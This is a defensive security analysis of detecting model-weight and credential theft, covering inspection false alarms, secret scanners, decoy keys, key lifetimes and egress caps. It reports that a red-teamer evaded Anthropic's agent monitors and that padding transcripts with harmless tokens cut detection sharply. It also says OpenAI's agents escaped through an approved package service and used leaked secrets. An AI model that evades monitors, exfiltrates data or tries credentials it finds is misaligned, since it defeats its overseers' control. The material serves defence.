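Inspecting outgoing messages for stolen keys can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service sends a billion messages a day, and its inspection software wrongly flags one harmless message in a million. At ten minutes each, the resulting 1,000 false alarms a day would take about 167 hours to investigate, or the full working day of about 21 people. If one message a day does contain a stolen key and the software catches it, only one of that day's 1,001 alarms is real.

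One in a million is also a very optimistic error rate. In April 2026, the monitors that Anthropic uses on its internal AI agents flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of traffic, depending on the monitor. At 1%, a billion messages would produce 10 million flags, and 500,000 would remain after Anthropic's second-stage filter, which discards 95% of them. The comparison is loose because those monitors check for many kinds of misbehaviour in a much smaller volume of traffic, but 1% is 10,000 times higher than one in a million.

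Inspection also misses some misbehaviour. When a METR employee looked for ways around Anthropic's monitoring, the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. On another test, with 20 difficult cases, the current monitor caught 87%, but this fell to 32% when Anthropic placed 200,000 tokens of harmless material before and after the misbehaviour. Anthropic considers the padded test less representative because in practice it runs the monitor many times during a long transcript.

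Grouping alarms by account can make them far more useful. If the billion messages come from 100 million equally active accounts and errors are random, two false alarms will fall on the same account in one day only about once every 200 days. A repeat is therefore worth investigating. Grouping helps catch someone who hides weights in answers to the same accounts for months, provided the software recognises even a small share of the messages. It may not help catch someone sending a key, which may need only one message and so never raise a second alarm.

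Inspection makes more sense on connections with little traffic. A machine that signs software updates might send 100,000 messages a day, and at the same error rate, inspecting them would produce one false alarm every ten days. The company also knows which keys that machine holds, so it can search for those exact strings with practically no false alarms.

Exact searches catch careless thieves and accidental leaks but miss secrets that have been encoded. Hugging Face's simple search of its logs, for instance, found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. Filters that look for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of numbers, are easy to install but also easy to evade, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

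### What secret scanners find

Companies also search their own code for secrets left there by mistake. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, tested nine scanners on 818 public code repositories. The repositories came from SecretBench, a benchmark whose creators labelled candidate secrets by hand and judged 4,457 different ones to be genuine. The table shows four of the tools. A secret counts as found if the tool reported at least one copy.

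| Tool | Alerts | Share of alerts that were genuine | Share of secrets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

None of the nine scanners did well on both measures. Some look for strings that seem random, but this is less reliable than it sounds. TruffleHog scored "ThisIsAReallyLongString" as slightly more random than a jumble of letters and digits. The tools have probably improved since 2023, but the trade-off between missed secrets and false alarms is hard to avoid. Basak and colleagues warn that people stop using a scanner that raises too many false alarms.

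Asking the issuer removes most of the doubt about whether a suspected key works. Demir and colleagues ran a scanner on websites, and it flagged about 2 million possible credentials for 14 services. The issuers' systems confirmed 1,748 of them, including 181 OpenAI keys. Many of the rest had never been keys, and others were real keys that no longer worked.

How reliably a scanner can detect a key depends heavily on the key's format. The scanner's pattern for GitHub tokens matched any 40-character string of a common type, and only about one match in 16,000 was a working token. Telegram's tokens have a distinctive structure, and 85% of matches were working tokens. An AI company can make the keys it issues easier to find by giving them a recognisable format, which takes almost no effort.

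An exposed key can keep working long after someone finds it. The exposed keys had been public for an average of 12 months. After the researchers notified the owners, the number of exposures fell by half within two weeks, but working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After nearly six months, 660 still worked. Many owners had apparently deleted the key from the page but left it active, even though someone might already have copied it.

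Revocation rates varied widely between services. Owners or issuers cancelled 55% of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys within the two weeks, but only one Telegram token. Automation may be one reason. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, AWS restricts many keys that it finds in public code without waiting for their owners. An issuer is well placed to do this because it can recognise its own keys and disable them.

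All of this evidence concerns keys that people published by accident. It doesn't measure how often a scanner would catch a thief sending a key through an encrypted connection, which is harder. Scanning still reduces the number of exposed secrets, and OpenAI's agents used several that other people had left in public.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is a warning, even if the defender missed the theft. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that a decoy can also reveal a thief's infrastructure when the original break-in went undetected.

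How well decoys work depends on how many credentials the thief tries. If OpenAI had mixed 50 decoys into its store of 956 secrets, an intruder who tried one secret at random would have had about a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance would have been 64% after 20 attempts and over 99% after 100. Decoys are therefore much more likely to catch an intruder who takes everything and tries it than one who knows which key to take.

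The calculation assumes that the thief can't tell which credentials are fake, which is hard to ensure. According to *PHANTOM*, a skilled attacker will recognise a decoy made from a generic template because it lacks the names and settings typical of the target organisation.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but indirect. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an exercise in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly referring customers to a private lender. Fake applications made up 20% of the list, and the experimenters detected all the loans the students referred. Results from students handling loan applications may not apply to professional thieves stealing credentials.

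In 2013, two researchers proposed that companies store decoy passwords next to the real ones. More than a decade later, no major login platform had adopted the idea, according to Das and Kundu (2025) in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*. They attribute this to unsolved problems with realism, reliability and fitting the decoys into existing systems.

The significance of an alert also depends on where the decoy is placed. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security-monitoring service, posted decoy AWS keys publicly on GitHub and began receiving alerts within minutes. The writer soon turned the alerts off because there were so many, almost all from a single company. Alerts from a public decoy mostly measure how many people are scanning, but even one alert from a private store that few people open deserves attention. That alert might come from an AI agent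 that tries every key it finds when it gets stuck, which a developer would want to know about anyway.

### Keys that last an hour

A key valid for 90 days is exposed 2,160 times as long as a key valid for one hour. How much protection the shorter life gives depends on how quickly the thief acts. If someone copies a key at a random moment in its life and waits before using it, the chance that it has expired by then is the delay divided by the key's lifetime.

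| Delay before use | One-hour key | One-day key | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 12 hours | 0% | 50% | 99% |
| 3 days | 0% | 0% | 97% |

Unit 42 found that criminals who steal computing power were using exposed AWS keys within five minutes of the keys appearing on GitHub. Against an automated thief that fast, even a key that expires after ten minutes would work half the time. Other thieves are slower. Some of the decoys described by the SANS Internet Storm Center went untested for days, by which time a one-hour key would have expired.

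A short credential lifetime also limits what a fast thief can do, but an hour is enough to copy files or, worse, to create another credential that lasts longer. A one-hour key that can issue new keys may therefore be more dangerous than a 90-day key that can only read one folder. An intruder who stays in the system can wait for the next key, so short lifetimes work best against someone who gets in once and leaves.

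Restricting a credential to approved locations stops some thieves who act quickly, because a stolen copy fails on their own computers however soon they try it. Anthropic has such restrictions but has not published how often they block an attempt. The restrictions do not stop a thief who works from an approved location, as Anthropic's contractors apparently did.

### Lists of approved destinations

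A list of approved destinations works regardless of payload size, but data can still leave through the destinations it allows. The evidence for such lists comes mostly from individual cases, which tend to show how the lists fail, as when OpenAI's agents got out through an approved package service.

A useful review of approved destinations would cover whether outsiders can open accounts at each one, whether it passes data on to anywhere else, and whether the machine needs to send it data or only download from it. In many cases the machine only needs to download, so the company can block almost all uploads to that destination. Download requests still carry some information, as the research on DNS lookups demonstrated, so a patient thief might still get a key out, but could no longer do it by uploading to an outsider's file-sharing account.

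### What the contractors' key suggests

Anthropic later said it cut off the contractors within 90 minutes of learning about their access, but they had already had about two weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. Noticing the access after one day would have cut that time by about 93%. In late April, VKTR reported that Anthropic hadn't confirmed whether it had revoked the access described in the press, which may have been the same case.

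Many companies practise revoking credentials, and this case suggests practising detecting their theft as well. A security team could have a colleague use a "stolen" key realistically and count the hours until someone notices. If that takes two weeks, buying a faster revocation system is a waste of money.

The contractors were using models outside their assigned work, so Anthropic might have caught them on the first day simply by comparing each request with the list of assignments. A system that can make that comparison can also refuse the request, which is better than sending an alert. If the key belonged to a project allowed to use Mythos Preview, the system would have had to check the person as well as the key.

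### When the balance should change

The value of an egress limit depends on the size of the weights. If a security team needs two days to recognise and stop a theft, a cap of 1 TB a day is low enough to protect a model larger than 2 TB, but not one the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) or a 5 TB model that a thief has compressed to 719 GB. If a developer's best models shrink to these sizes and it can't lower the cap, it should move monitoring effort from the network boundary to storage access and model outputs.

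Sending video would also require a higher cap. A million clips a day at 10 MB each come to 10 TB. A service that already sends 1 TB of text a day would need a daily cap of 11 TB, and 5 TB of weights could then leave in 11 hours. Before giving up on the cap, the developer should try to keep the video systems separate from the servers that hold the language model, as Brown and colleagues suggested for images and speech.

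Better inspection software would be a reason to spend more on reading messages. At one false alarm per billion messages, a service that handles a billion messages a day would have about one false alarm a day, which one person could investigate in a morning. The software would still have to catch a worthwhile share of real leaks, which a low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee.

Developers should focus more of their monitoring on credentials if their agents have broader permissions. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but if a developer lets its agents create accounts or issue keys, one compromised agent can turn a single credential into many. The developer should then set an alert for every new credential an agent creates before putting more effort into measuring how much data leaves its systems.
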